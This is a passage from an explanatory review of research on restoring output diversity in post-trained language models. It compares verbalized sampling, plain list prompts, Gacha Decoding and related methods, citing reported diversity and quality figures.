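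A plain list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of the same improvement on the automatic score. In the human ratings, it achieved 93% of the improvement for jokes, but only about a third for poems and almost none for stories. The probabilities may therefore matter more for longer creative texts.

On questions with at least 20 correct answers, verbalized sampling (VS) did only slightly better than plain lists. In 100 responses, VS found 67% of the correct answers, plain lists found 64% and direct prompting found 10%. With both list methods, 96% of the answers given were correct, compared with 100% for direct prompting.

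Zhang and colleagues also varied the token temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on the poem task. VS balanced quality and diversity better than either alternative, and changing the temperature improved that balance further. Asking for a list and raising the temperature therefore seem to add variety in different ways.

The claim that VS recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity comes from poems by one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, after DPO. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With VS, it stayed at about 30 at every stage of post-training. VS avoided the loss from DPO but recovered only part of the loss from supervised fine-tuning.

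### Do the probabilities help?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that VS performed about the same as, or worse than, a simple request for all possible answers. Their measure divides the total quality score of all distinct answers by the highest possible total for the same number of answers. They also tried both requests in the format from the VS paper, which puts the instructions in a system prompt and each answer between tags. The table shows the results for 50 answers.

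| Model and questions | Simple request: list | Simple request: list with probabilities | VS format: list | VS format: list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixed set of answers | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 8B, fixed set of answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

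Adding probabilities to the simple request lowered the score in three of four cases. Adding them to the VS format never lowered the score, and it noticeably raised Llama's score on questions with a fixed set of answers. But the simple request scored higher than the VS format in every row, so the choice of format mattered more than the probabilities.

The two groups' results can both be right. Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five answers at a time and measured how much the answers differed, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and also took quality into account. A longer list gives the model more chances to avoid repeating itself, whether or not the list includes probabilities.

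Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of several real chatbot requests, using a randomly chosen model for each request. Asking for all the answers in one list instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Answers later in a list tended to be worse.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) independently confirmed that VS improves on ordinary sampling. It tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kind of automatic score. For full stories, diversity rose from 30.2 to 42.1 and from 29.9 to 40.7. For continuations of books, it rose from 18.5 to 31.9 and from 16.7 to 31.6. Quality rose in all four tests. *PRISM* didn't test plain lists, so its results can't show whether the probabilities helped.

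They also developed a method that changes the model itself. They fine-tune it on several different good responses to each prompt and add random noise to its internal representation of certain special tokens. Varying the noise then produces different responses. Diversity was within two points of VS's in all four tests, but quality was 6 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale.

### Letting dice choose

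Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, take the random choice away from the language model. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model names the decisions that will shape the response, such as a story's setting, main character and point of view.
2. For the first decision, it lists several different options, and a random number generator picks one with equal chances.
3. It does the same for each later decision, taking the earlier choices into account.
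4. It combines the choices into several possible plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response.

Making decisions in sequence produces many more combinations than a single list could hold. With five options for each of four decisions, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Earlier choices also change the later options. For example, a story set in ancient Rome might involve gladiators, who may never appear in a general list of story ideas.

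Geng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to generate 256 responses to each open-ended chat request in a set. They counted only responses whose quality score was above 95% of direct sampling's average on the same prompt. By this measure, their method was 7.1 times as diverse as direct sampling. It needed about 55 responses to match the variety of 256 responses from plain lists, and was 20.7 times as efficient as VS.

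In these tests, plain lists often beat every earlier method, including VS. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned list length and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, while earlier studies collected about 8 to 32. When a user needs hundreds of answers, repeated short lists may contain many of the same items.

### Can prompting help if the loss is in the weights?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that a collapse caused by training data "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". That conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes mainly from suppressing the Think models' reasoning and doesn't include tests of VS or plain lists.

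Ordinary repeated sampling helps less when a model's answers have collapsed toward similar ones. A model trained only with reinforcement learning and a Think model that answered without reasoning each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the first model but by only 7 for the Think model, whose correct answers were half as varied.

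Even if training has caused a lasting loss of variety in the weights, prompting can increase it in the output, because the same weights produce a different distribution for each prompt. Suppose a model answers a request for one joke with the same joke 95% of the time. It may still be able to write four others, and a request for five jokes could produce all five. Picking one at random from that list then gives each joke a 20% chance.

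Lists can also lack variety. If the model writes the same five jokes in every list, a thousand requests will yield only those five, even if the base model could produce hundreds. Prompting also can't recover an idea that the model no longer lists under any prompt.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides evidence of both effects. The researchers replaced some layers of post-trained models with the corresponding layers from before post-training. Given the same VS prompt, the altered models gave more varied answers than the unaltered ones in all three model families, with high precision. VS therefore hadn't recovered everything that post-training had made less likely.

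### Why success doesn't identify the cause

Asking a model for a list of answers should help if typicality bias caused it to collapse, but it should also help if the cause was narrow fine-tuning data, a small β, or chance during reinforcement learning. Any of these can make a single answer dominate without removing the model's ability to list others.

After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu 3 scored about 30 for diversity with verbalized sampling (VS) and 20.8 with direct prompting. The model had not yet trained on any preference pairs, so typicality bias in its own preference training can't explain the variety that VS recovered at that stage. That bias could explain why direct prompting lost about half of its remaining diversity during DPO, but so could other small differences in reward.

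Geng and colleagues' method produces variety even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Greedy decoding makes any model give the same response to the same prompt every time, whether or not its reward favored typical text. The method avoids this by using the random number generator to change the model's input.

Researchers could add a list prompt to the proposed experiment that trains policies with and without an extra α log π_ref term in the reward. If the list prompt increased variety more for the policy trained with the term, that would show that list prompts can counteract typicality bias.
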